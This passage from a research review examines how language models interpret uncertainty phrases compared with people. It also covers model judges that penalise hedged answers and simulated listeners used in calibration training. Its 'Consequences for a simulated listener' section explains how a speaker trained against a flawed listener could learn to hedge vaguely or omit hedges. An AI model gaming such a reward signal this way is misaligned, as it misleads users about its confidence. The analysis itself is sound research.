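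For comparison, a model that always answered 50 would be wrong by 25 points on average, because that is the average distance of a random number from the middle of the scale. A model that gives only k different numbers has an expected error of at least 25/k points. At best, each number is in the middle of a stretch of the scale 100/k points wide, and the average distance from the middle of that stretch is a quarter of its width. GPT-5.5 gave 15 different numbers, so its expected error was at least about 1.7 points.

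| Model | Average error | Best possible with its range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 | 1.3 |
| (always answering 50) | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 | 3.1 |

Larger models generally had much smaller errors. GPT-5 had an error of 4.6 points, GPT-5.4 mini 9.0 and GPT-5.4 nano 26.8. The larger Gemma 4 model, with an error of 7.6, did far better than the 8B version, which often chose about three different phrases when given the same number five times. Four small models did worse than always answering 50 would have, and Mistral-7B's results were statistically indistinguishable from random pairings of its own answers. Using a small model as a simulated listener is therefore risky without first checking how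 it reads hedges.

The failures may come more from misreading the scale than from misunderstanding the hedges. In preliminary tests, some models treated higher numbers as less likely, so the main prompt explained the direction of the scale at greater length than the round-trip prompts did. A model that reversed the scale would be wrong by 50 points on average. If it did so half the time and was otherwise wrong by 5 points, its average error would be 27.5 points, close to that of the four small models. A clearer prompt could probably prevent some of these errors.

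A model can have a low error and still attach different probabilities to hedges than people do. For example, a model that uses "likely" to mean 90% and also interprets it as 90% would have no error on this test. If the model served as both speaker and simulated listener, its use of "likely" would look accurate in training, even though most people would take the word to mean a lower probability.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

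*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) compares chatbots' interpretations of ten probability words with a meta-analysis of how people interpret such words in health care. The researchers wrote questions in the voice of patients and put them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbots often gave no number (GPT-4o declined 93.5% of the time), so the researchers added an instruction that required one.

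| Study | Wording | Human benchmark | Models minus people, "likely" | Models minus people, "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues (GPT-4) | in 15 sentences | medians of 123 people | +15 | not tested |
| Petridis and colleagues (19 models) | bare word | averages from 20 studies | about +5, averaged with "unlikely" | +14 |
| Jackson and colleagues (4 models) | patient's question | averages from a medical meta-analysis | −3 | −13 |

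For "unlikely", "probable", "likely" and "very likely", the four chatbots' average was within 3 percentage points of the human average. For "possible", the chatbots averaged 30% and people 43%, whereas the chatbots' average was the higher one with bare words. Individual models ranged from 14% to 56%. The gaps were larger for words about frequency. People put "usual" at 75%, while the chatbots averaged 42% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave only 15%. So agreement on "likely" doesn't guarantee agreement on other words.

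Tang and colleagues' findings conflict with Petridis and colleagues' partly because the two papers emphasize different results. Petridis and colleagues lead with the order of the phrases, on which models and people agree. Tang and colleagues count the phrases to which models and people assign significantly different probabilities, and their test could detect small differences. "Probable" counted as a mismatch even though GPT-3.5's median was only 5 points from the human median. The count of 12 mismatches out of 17 therefore makes the gaps seem larger than they are.

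The choice of human benchmark matters at least as much. If people in the 123-person survey read "likely" as about 65%, as Kejriwal's example suggests, their reading was at the low end of the human results. The average was 72% in the medical meta-analysis and 75% in Wintle and colleagues' study. Against that 75%, GPT-4's 80% would be 5 points too high instead of 15. That 10-point difference is about the size of the shift that Petridis and colleagues found with newer models. Medians can also exaggerate a gap, because people favour round numbers. If slightly more than half of a group answers 70% and the rest answer 80%, the median is 70%. If a few people then switched to 80%, the median would rise to 80% while the average barely changed.

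Context can also shift models' readings of hedges, as it shifts people's. In the medical study, the severity of the condition or anxious wording in the question significantly changed the reading for 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word. A test on bare words leaves out these influences, but a simulated listener in training always reads hedges attached to a particular answer.

The models' age may explain some of the remaining gap, but no study has compared old and new models with the same prompts and the same people. Belem and colleagues found that larger, newer models such as GPT-4 consistently matched typical human readings, whereas Tang and colleagues found GPT-3.5 closer to people than GPT-4. Petridis and colleagues conclude that making models larger does not reliably remove the upward shift. Duan and colleagues also report different probabilities for models and people, but they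 calculated the models' values from how often answers with each phrase were right, which measures how models use hedges, not how they read them.

A reasonable guess is that the probability a large recent model attaches to a common word such as "likely" or "probable" differs from the average reader's by about 5 percentage points. "Possible" and the frequency words need separate checks, ideally with human readers who see the same sentences as the model.

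### Ten runs are not ten readers

Models vary much less than people in how they read a phrase. Ten answers from one model are closer to one person answering the same question ten times than to a survey of ten people. Tang and colleagues' 15 answers per phrase also came from one model, reading 15 different sentences, so they were not a sample of readers.

Raising the temperature does not reliably make a model's answers vary as much as people's. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a study of how "only" and "even" affect ratings of ability, a model gave the top rating in every "only" trial, even at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature adds randomness only among answers that already have a reasonable probability, so if nearly all of the probability is on one answer, repeated sampling keeps returning it. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*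 (2026) tested higher temperatures on judgments of how likely an inference was. Models often began producing endless random text before their answers varied as much as people's did.

Combining different models helps more. In the same experiments, pooled answers from several models came closer to the spread of human answers, though people still matched one another better. A panel of models can vary less than people do. When each of the 19 models' probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" in the bare-word study are added together, the sums have a standard deviation of about 5 points. Wintle and colleagues' readers had standard deviations of 13 points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely", so the standard deviation of their sums must be at least 8 points, however the two answers are related, and would be about 25 if they were unrelated.

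A simulated listener whose average reading matches people's can therefore still make a hedge seem to work better than it does. If it always returns the same reading, it leaves out the disagreement between readers, which for "unlikely" adds about 0.043 to a human audience's Brier score.

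## Do language models treat uncertainty phrases consistently?

A simulated listener should read "probable" the same way whether or not it agrees with the claim that follows. ChatGPT did not do this in June 2024, when Belem and colleagues asked it to write headlines for two short passages with the same structure. In one, scientists thought it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and in the other, that early vaccination causes autism. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" the first claim, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" for the second. In a separate test, it agreed with the climate claim and disagreed with the vaccine claim. An editor might welcome the softer vaccine headline, but the two headlines would give readers different impressions of how sure the scientists were, even though both passages used the same word.

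### Claims that nobody can check

To measure this effect, Belem and colleagues first needed a baseline of human readings that did not depend on the readers' own opinions. They wrote 60 statements that nobody could check, about future events, half-known facts, possessions and preferences, and combined them with 14 phrases in sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". Participants judged how likely Maria thought the statement was, rather than how likely they thought it was themselves. Each of the 94 participants answered 28 questions, two for each phrase, on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five.

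Ten models then answered the same questions. The researchers compared them with people using proportional agreement, which scores each answer by how common it was among people's answers. If 30% of people's answers for "likely" were 70, a model that answers 70 scores 30. A model's overall score is the average over its answers and over the 14 phrases. A listener that always gave the most common human answer would score 27.6, the maximum. The average participant scored 17.6, and seven of the ten models scored significantly higher.

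Like the comparison by Maloney and colleagues, this measure favours a listener whose answers don't vary. If people's answers to a phrase split 50%, 30% and 20% among three numbers, the average person scores 38, while a listener who always gives the most common answer scores 50. The middle half of people's answers to a phrase covered 15 points on average, while the middle half of GPT-4's covered about 1.

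Proportional agreement also gives no credit for being close. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B were equally far from people's average readings, at 5.6 points per phrase, but scored 18.9 and 23.6 respectively. GPT-4o presumably chose numbers that people tend to avoid. For training a speaker, this distance matters more than matching people's most common answer. The same seven models also did better than the average participant on distance.

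### When the listener knows the answer

In the other half of the experiment, Belem and colleagues turned each of 30 easy trivia questions into a true statement and a false one, such as that New York is known as the Big Apple or as the Big Orange. A new group of 89 people and the same ten models read these statements in the same kind of sentence and again judged only what the speaker believed. The models could tell which statements were true. When asked directly, GPT-4 correctly classified all the true statements and 93% of the false ones, and it answered "unknown" for the statements nobody could check.

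| Listener | Agreement, uncheckable | Agreement, checkable | Mean error, uncheckable | Mean error, checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 25.4 | 21.3 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4 | 22.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6 | 18.9 | 5.6 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9 | 15.2 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| Average person | 17.6 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 9.4 |

All ten models agreed less with the baseline readings when the claims were checkable. Their scores fell by 4.3 on average, compared with 0.9 for people. The six models with the highest agreement read the same phrase an average of 7.0 points lower when the claim was false than when it was true. People also read the phrase lower when the claim was false, but the difference was much smaller.

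The models were mixing the listener's belief with the speaker's. One can picture the result as a weighted average:

reading = (1 − w) × value of the phrase + w × listener's own belief.

If the listener is certain of the facts, its own belief is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so the gap between the two readings is exactly w. An average gap of 7 points therefore means about 7% of the reading came from the facts and the rest from the phrase.

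For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points, so the facts mattered about as much as the word. If that figure is an average over the same six models, this phrase accounts for half of the overall gap, and the other 13 phrases average less than 4 points. "Possible" is the word most likely to show a large gap because it has two meanings, and a listener choosing between them may rely on other information.

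Averages can hide errors in how a model reads hedges, because readings that are too high for true claims and too low for false ones partly cancel out. GPT-4's mean error fell from 4.6 to 3.8 points on checkable claims, but this does not show that knowledge of the facts improved its reading of hedges.

Some of the gap may be reasonable. People are usually surer of true statements than of false ones, so a listener who hears that Gary thinks it "likely" that New York is the Big Apple may think he is surer than he says. But the human participants presumably also knew most of the answers, and they adjusted much less. Even a reasonable adjustment is a problem if the simulated listener stands in for people who don't know the answer, as people asking a chatbot usually don't.

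The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. On 400 statements from school science tests, every model except the smallest gave higher readings for true claims than for false ones, by 5.9 to 17.3 points. Belem and colleagues describe these gaps as smaller than the ones for trivia, which is hard to reconcile with the trivia average of 7.0 points. When they repeated the trivia test on three OpenAI models, using the probabilities each model assigned to its possible answers instead of only its top answer, the gaps were 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT. So 7 points is probably a low estimate.

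All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and there appears to be no replication on newer ones. Petridis and colleagues tested 19 more recent models, but only on uncertainty words by themselves, with no claim to agree or disagree with, so their results can't show whether the effect persists. Newer models may still show it. Llama 3 70B had the largest gap on the science statements, and a model with more factual knowledge has more beliefs of its own that can influence how it reads the words.

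### Judges that mark hedged answers down

Model judges, which grade other models' answers, can make the reverse mistake by grading an answer's accuracy differently because it contains a hedge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested five judges on 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot, which people had already marked right or wrong. GPT-4o then added epistemic markers to the answers, drawn from the 20 hedges and 20 expressions of confidence that language models use most, and people checked the results. Each judge saw the question, one version of the answer and a reference answer, so it could grade the answer without relying on the marker.

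The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's right answers.

| Judge | No marker | Expression of confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

Hedges also made most judges stricter with wrong answers. Llama 3 8B correctly rejected 47% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they had no marker and 87% when they had a hedge. So it treated hedges as evidence of an error, rather than simply being confused by them, even though it could have compared the answer with the reference. The wording of some hedges may have contributed to this. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict grader could take for a refusal.

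People did not react this way. Nine people graded 100 of the answers, with three people assigned to each version, and their accuracy was 87.3% without markers, 87.3% with expressions of confidence and 87.0% with hedges. Over the full set of right and wrong answers, hedges lowered accuracy by about 10 points for GPT-4o, about 1 point for Llama 3 70B and not at all for GPT-4 Turbo. A sample of 100 answers can't rule out a human bias of two or three points, but it would probably have revealed a ten-point bias. The experiment therefore doesn't show that all five judges differ from people.

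The bias was more consistent when judges chose between two answers. Lee and colleagues made 823 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same instruction. Llama 3 8B chose the right answer 77.0% of the time when neither answer contained a marker, but only 46.8% of the time when only the right answer contained a hedge. GPT-4o fell from 93.3% to 88.3%, and GPT-4 Turbo from 92.9% to 86.3%. In a further test, Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's answers over GPT-3.5 Turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

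A follow-up suggests that the penalty on single answers depends heavily on how researchers word the hedges. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) used GPT-4o mini to judge short factual answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In a pilot with 80 answers, the model accepted 95% of correct answers without a hedge but only 60% of those with one. The researchers then found that some of their Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous. After they rewrote the templates and enlarged the set to 5,120 answers, the penalty disappeared, with the model accepting 99.8% of correct answers without a hedge and 99.9% of those with one.

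The preference in pairs remained after the repair. When both answers were right, GPT-4o mini chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 comparisons and declared a tie in the other four, although it was free to declare a tie every time. Correctness still outweighed assertiveness, since it chose the hedged answer in 1,277 of the 1,280 comparisons where only that answer was right. The answers were very short and their hedges mild, such as "I think" and "probably", which may be why GPT-4o mini did so much better than the judges in the earlier study.

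### Reading a hedge and using one

So far, the models have been listeners or judges, but much of the research that compares models' hedges with people's studies how sure a speaker is, or how often it is right, when it writes a phrase. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) separates this from the phrase's effect on a listener. It defines an utterance's uncertainty as one minus the probability that a listener would give the claim after hearing it in context. By this definition, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" is more uncertain than "Bournemouth" if it leaves a listener less convinced, regardless of how much the speaker knows about English cities.

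Duan and colleagues' table of 115 phrases began with values taken from human readings. Their method VOCAL replaces these with values fitted to how the phrases are used. Each phrase has a value between 0 and 1, and an answer's score c is the average value of its phrases. An optimiser adjusts the values to reduce a loss, which is −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one, so that right answers tend to score high and wrong answers low.

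A simple case shows what the fitted value measures. Suppose a phrase appears alone in a right answers and b wrong ones. The total cost is

−a log c − b log(1 − c),

which is smallest at c = a/(a + b), the share of those answers that are right. No listener appears anywhere in this calculation. If a model wrote "banana" before its right answers and nowhere else, the fitted value of "banana" would approach 1.

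Such values help a program decide which answers to trust. For GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, using them instead of the human table raised the AUROC from 0.41 to about 0.6. They don't help users, who don't have the fitted table and will still read "likely" as people do.

Duan and colleagues nevertheless attribute much of the difference between the two tables to divergent interpretations of the phrases, which is implausible given GPT-4o's results. On science exam questions, its fitted value was 0.000 for "likely" and 0.355 for "very likely", against human values of 0.66 and 0.85. But Belem and colleagues also measured how GPT-4o reads 14 phrases, including these two, and its readings differed from people's by only 5.6 points on average. If it had read "likely" as 0% and "very likely" as 36%, those two errors alone would have pushed the average above 8 points. This suggests that GPT-4o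 reads "likely" much as people do, even if it may use the word oddly.

Even as measures of use, the fitted values need care:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo's values on medical exam questions were 0.997 for "likely" and 0.008 for "highly likely". One of the exam questions that the paper prints asks for the "most likely" cause, so a model may often repeat the word from the question without hedging at all.
- All 23 of GPT-4o's values on the science questions are multiples of 1/31, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's on the same questions are multiples of 1/25. This pattern would arise if someone had rounded the values to two decimals and then stretched them so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. In that case, 0.000 for "likely" means only that it tied for last place, and GPT-4o may have been right quite often when it used the word.
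- To steady the values of rare phrases, VOCAL pulls phrases together if they share many three-character sequences. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct sequences, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The pull is weak, but for this pair it is in the wrong direction.

### A scale of the model's own

A model could use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" only when it was very confident, a reader who knew this could take "perhaps" as a sign of high confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this kind of consistency on 11 sets of questions.

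They first estimated how sure a model was of each sentence in its answer by sampling more answers to the same question and calculating the share that did not contradict the sentence. The marker internal confidence of a phrase is the average of these shares over all the sentences in which the model used it. If a model writes "I think" in 50 sentences and, on average, 80% of the additional answers do not contradict the sentence, its marker internal confidence for "I think" is 0.8. This measures confidence, not accuracy, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time counts as sure.

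The researchers then calculated seven measures of consistency, and the table gives five of them for four of the models. The errors are the average distance between a phrase's value and the model's confidence in new sentences that use the phrase, in either the same set of questions or a different one. The spreads are standard deviations divided by the mean. The last column shows how closely the order of the phrases matches between question sets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

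| Model | Error, same set | Error, different set | Spread of one phrase across sets | Spread of phrases within a set | Agreement in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The phrases' values were fairly reliable within one set of questions but less so in a different set, where GPT-5's error more than doubled. The values were also close together. If GPT-5's phrases averaged 0.8, a spread of 0.16 would put a typical phrase only about 0.13 from that average. In 12 of the 13 models, the value of a single phrase varied more between sets of questions than the values of different phrases varied within a set. The subject of a question may therefore be a better guide to how sure such a model is than the hedge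 it chose.

Question difficulty explains part of the shift. In eight of the models, the correlation between a phrase's value and the model's accuracy across question sets was at least 0.6. "I think" therefore tends to accompany higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones. Base rates affect people's readings in a similar way.

The order of the phrases looks more stable, with an agreement of 0.68 or more in 11 of the models, but Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Without it, the agreement fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stability in these two models therefore came mostly from the difference between hedging and not hedging, and the ranking of "probably" against "I think" could easily change from one subject to the next. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, with an agreement that stayed at about 0.78.

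When the researchers told four models that they had good access to their own uncertainty, the phrases' values moved closer together in all four. Qwen3-8B's spread, for example, fell from 0.18 to 0.11. Earlier work had found that the same instruction improves how well a model's wording matches its confidence when people interpret the words, so a model can apparently come closer to human usage without itself distinguishing more finely between the phrases.

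### Consequences for a simulated listener

A listener that mixes in its own beliefs can credit a speaker with information that the wording does not contain. Suppose a speaker says "probably" before every answer and is right 70% of the time. People who read "probably" as 70% and don't know the subject have a Brier score of 0.210 and an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose a simulated listener knows all the answers and gives its own beliefs a 7% weight. It reads "probably" as 72% before right answers and 65% before wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.182, and its AUROC is 1 because every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

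This listener could also reward the speaker for being vague. Suppose that "possible" means 50% and that the listener gives its own belief a weight of one half, roughly the weight implied by the 49.5-point gap. It then reads "possible" as 75% before right answers and 25% before wrong ones. If the speaker switches from "probably" to "possible" for every answer, its Brier score with the simulated listener improves from 0.182 to 0.063. With people who read "possible" as 50%, the score worsens from 0.210 to 0.250. Training would push the speaker towards the word that is least informative to people, because the listener can rely most on its own knowledge when it reads that word.

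Telling the listener to judge only the speaker's confidence may not stop it from mixing in the facts. The prompt from Belem and colleagues asked for the probability from the speaker's perspective, and the models still mixed in the facts. Hiding the answer from the listener is safer. Mixing also makes a listener that is wrong about a fact underestimate the speaker's confidence in a correct answer, so the speaker has to sound surer than it should to compensate.

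A listener should lower its estimate after a hedge. But if it reacts more to the presence of a hedge than to its strength, it will give "I'm fairly sure" and "It might be" similar probabilities, and a speaker that is right 80% of the time might do better not to hedge at all. The study by Lee and colleagues doesn't show whether its judges would read hedges this way, because they gave verdicts rather than probabilities. The risk is clearer for a judge that chooses the better of two replies. If it behaves like GPT-4o mini, it will nearly always prefer the assertive reply when both are right, and a speaker trained on its choices will learn to leave out hedges even when it is unsure.

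Inconsistent use matters less if the listener stays fixed, since training changes how the speaker uses its phrases anyway. It matters a lot if someone builds the listener from the speaker's own usage, for instance by using VOCAL's fitted values as readings. If each answer contained a single phrase, such a listener would read every phrase as the share of answers with that phrase that are right, and its ECE on the fitted answers would be close to zero whatever the speaker wrote. GPT-3.5 Turbo's fitted value for "not certain" on science questions was 0.960. People would take the phrase as a warning, but training with a listener that read it as 0.960 would not discourage the speaker from using it for its best answers.

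Researchers don't know whether models that use a phrase differently from one subject to another also read it differently. The test in which models turned numbers into words and back comes closest to answering this, but the researchers supplied the numbers, so the models never expressed their own uncertainty. Measuring how a recent model uses and reads the same phrases on the same questions would settle this without human participants.

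## How well do model listeners judge the confidence of whole answers?

A simulated listener in training reads whole answers, which are harder to judge than single phrases. "I'm not really sure about this, but I think it may be episode 2" contains three hedges, and no simple rule for combining them works in general. Averaging the pooled human values for "not sure", "I think" and "may" gives a plausible 0.52. But under this rule, adding "there is no doubt at all" to "I'm certain" could never make an answer sound surer than the stronger phrase alone, because an average can't exceed its highest value. A hedge may also cover only part of an answer, as in "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". An answer can express doubt without any hedge, as in "either the first or the second episode". Longer explanations also make people more confident.

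Refusals are also a problem, because "I don't know" makes no claim to which a listener could assign a probability. A text can also be firm about how little anyone knows. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, trained a version of GPT-4o to score how assertive a text sounds. The model gave 0.68 out of 1 to a numbered list of reasons why a claim about hospital costs is difficult to check. A listener that treated this score as a probability would conclude that the claim was probably true.

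### A judge of "decisiveness"

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, studied whether models hedge when they are unsure, so they had to measure how sure each answer sounds. They defined the decisiveness of a claim as the probability a reader would give it, judging only by the answer. This applies a listener's reading to a whole answer instead of a phrase. They prompted Gemini Ultra to extract the claim from each answer and score its decisiveness from 0 to 1, and included a few worked examples in which an answer with "I think" gets 0.8 and one with the three hedges above gets 0.6.

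To check the judge, the researchers rewrote 100 model answers to include hedges from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of 123 people. The judge's average score for each hedge generally agreed with the survey. But the survey covers only 18 phrases, and nobody rated the 100 answers. The check therefore assumes that people read a phrase such as "highly likely" the same way in a full answer as on a list. It also averages the judge's scores over five or six answers per phrase, which hides errors on individual answers.

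Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, repeated the check with 300 answers and compared the scores one answer at a time. The original set-up had a correlation of only 0.21 with the survey averages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A new prompt with Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.67. Averaging over five or six answers per phrase could raise these correlations to about 0.45 and 0.90 at most, so averaging alone doesn't explain why the original check looked so good. Gemini Ultra is not among the seven judges listed in the paper, and the old prompt may work worse with a different model. Either way, a decisiveness score depends heavily on the combination of prompt and model.

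The original prompt also gives refusals a score of 1.0. This didn't affect the results of the first study, because Yona and colleagues excluded refusals. Refusals would be harder to exclude from a training loop. The models refused about 1% of questions under a standard prompt and 10% when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty.

### Sentences that people rated

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of full sentences in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They took 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and gave the questions and correct answers to GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every question, each model wrote ten sentences at each of five levels of confidence: high, moderate, low, lowest, and complete uncertainty, which meant refusing to answer. The researchers sampled 10,000 of the 40,000 sentences.

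Five crowd workers rated each sentence on a slider from 0 (very uncertain) to 100 (very confident), ignoring whether it was true. The instructions included four examples, with "There's no doubt" at 100, "I believe" at 60, "It might have been" at 30 and a refusal at 0. The researchers rejected all ratings from any worker whose ratings of five check sentences differed too much from expert ratings, which left 50,000 ratings.

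A second filter was much stricter. The researchers identified the workers who consistently rated refusals 0, as instructed, and calculated the average and standard deviation of those workers' ratings at each intended level. They then discarded every rating, from any worker, that was more than one standard deviation from the average for that sentence's level. This left only 12,762 ratings. The test set consists of the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings, and each sentence's human score is the average of those ratings.

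Tao and colleagues compared three ways of predicting these scores. The first was the decisiveness prompt. The second was to ask a model directly for a number from 0 to 100, based only on the sentence's tone. The third was a mapper, a small language model trained to turn a sentence into a confidence score. They trained one version on model-written sentences labelled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 by intended confidence level, and another on human ratings of sentences that were not in the test set.

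| Listener | Mean squared error | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, decisiveness prompt | 385 | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked directly | 352 | 19 |
| GPT-5 nano, asked directly | 300 | 17 |
| GPT-5, decisiveness prompt | 278 | 17 |
| GPT-5 mini, asked directly | 192 | 14 |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 183 | 14 |
| Mapper trained on model labels | 85 | 9 |
| Mapper trained on human ratings | 51 | 7 |

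The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, so it gives large errors extra weight. The mapper is also much faster and cheaper. It scored a set of SimpleQA answers in 1.3 seconds on a local machine, while GPT-5 with the decisiveness prompt took nearly 11 minutes and cost about $3. Speed and cost could matter as much as accuracy in a training run that needs a score for every new answer.

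### What lies behind the error figures

The second filter removed much of the disagreement between readers. If all the workers had rated like the reliable ones, and their ratings had followed a bell curve, about 68% of the ratings would have survived, but only 26% did. If both groups had the same averages, the ratings as a whole must have been about three times as spread out as the reliable workers' ratings. Some of the discarded ratings were clearly careless, such as scores of 100 for refusals. But the filter can't separate careless workers from those who read "I believe" differently, and Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable for "I believe the answer is apple".

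The losses were also uneven. The sample contained roughly 2,000 sentences per level, but the test set has 988 moderate sentences, 428 low, 131 lowest, 64 high and 11 refusals. These numbers suggest that about half of the ratings for moderate sentences were kept, compared with one in six for high-confidence sentences and one in twelve for refusals. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well models judge very confident answers, which are the most dangerous when wrong.

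Because 61% of the sentences are at one level, even a listener that ignored the wording would do fairly well. If the human scores at the five levels averaged 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, like the labels for the first mapper, a listener that always answered 65 would have a typical error of 18 points. GPT-5 with the decisiveness prompt barely improves on that, and GPT-5 asked directly reduces it by about a quarter. The real averages are probably closer together than the labels, which would make the error from always answering 65 even smaller.

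The 11 refusals, fewer than 1% of the 1,622 sentences, may account for most of the gap between GPT-5's two results. If the decisiveness prompt scored them at 100 and people scored them at 0, each had a squared error of 10,000, and together they added 68 points to the mean squared error of 278. Without them, the judge's typical error would be about 15 points, close to the 14 points for the direct question.

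The comparison also favours the mapper. The filter kept ratings that were close to the average for the intended level, which makes the human scores easier to predict for any program that recognises that level. This may be why the first mapper came within 9 points without using any human ratings. The second was trained on sentences from the same pool, written by the same four models, with ratings that had passed the same filter, so it could learn this dataset's scale. GPT-5 could not, because the direct prompt lacked even the four examples that the workers saw. If GPT-5's scores were 10 points too high throughout, subtracting 10 from each would cut its mean squared error from 183 to 83, slightly better than the first mapper. A fair comparison would give GPT-5 the workers' instructions.

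A more basic problem with using these scores for a simulated listener is that the workers rated how confident a sentence sounded, not how likely the answer was to be right. Someone who says "it's a coin toss" is giving even odds but might sound very uncertain, which is 0 on the slider. Tao and colleagues nevertheless treat the mapper's scores as probabilities when they compute ECE. That may be harmless for "I believe" but not for the weakest hedges, where a low score could mean anything from even odds to near impossibility.

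Yeh and colleagues needed a model listener to help rewrite answers to a target confidence. They used three small models together, and the scores had a correlation of about 0.85 with the human ratings in this dataset. But their prompt included human-rated phrases from the same dataset, and the correlation would be the same if every score were too high or too low by the same amount. They also instructed the models to give a score near 100 to any sentence without a hedge. Yet Tao and colleagues give an example of an unhedged sentence, about a meeting in South Carolina, whose five human ratings average 78, so people seem to leave some room for doubt even when the speaker expresses none.

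### Assertiveness in longer texts

Ghafouri and colleagues had fourteen people rate the assertiveness of 800 longer texts on a scale from 0 to 10. The texts were persuasive arguments, newspaper comments, Reddit debates, science writing and a model's explanations of political claims. Individual raters' scores correlated with the group's average at 0.70 on average, ranging from 0.50 to 0.81. A model using the new prompt from Liu and colleagues reached 0.68 on the same texts. It therefore followed the group's average about as well as a typical rater did, although the raters had a small advantage because the average included their own scores.

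Liu and colleagues also report a mean squared error of 0.635, but this probably adds no information. If one rescales both sets of ratings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as Ghafouri and colleagues did to compare models, the error follows directly from the correlation r:

mean squared error = 2(1 − r).

For r = 0.68, that is 0.64. The rescaling removes any difference in average rating, so a model could rate every text two points too high without affecting the result. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether ratings rise and fall together, not whether a model's ratings are too high or too low on average.

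Their experiments also support the suspicion about Tao and colleagues' mapper. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on four of the five sources and tested it on the fifth, the rescaled error averaged 1.08, compared with roughly 0.6 when they trained it on all five. Always giving the average human rating would normally score 1. GPT-4o with a prompt alone did worse, at 1.26, and a fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter Llama model later reached 0.87. Training on human ratings helps, but much of the benefit can disappear when the type of text changes.

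In a separate survey, 467 Americans rated the assertiveness of GPT-4's explanations of political fact-checks. GPT-4o had rewritten each explanation in a more assertive and a less assertive version, with about the same length and evidence. Over all versions, the rank correlation between the fine-tuned model's scores and the human ratings was 0.59. Within each version it was much lower:

| Version | Rank correlation, model and people |
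|---|---|
| More assertive | 0.37 |
| Original | 0.40 |
| Less assertive | 0.05 |
| All together | 0.59 |

Much of the overall agreement therefore comes from telling the three versions apart, which is easy because the prompts asked for one to sound roughly like a chief executive and another like someone out of their depth. Among the less assertive texts, where agreement was weakest, the model's ranking was almost unrelated to people's. Judging by the p-values, there were only about 80 texts per version, so the true correlation could be as high as 0.3. The less assertive texts may also have been too alike to rank meaningfully. Still, the weak agreement matters because a speaker learning to hedge needs a listener that can tell one hedged answer from another.

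### Tone, length and level

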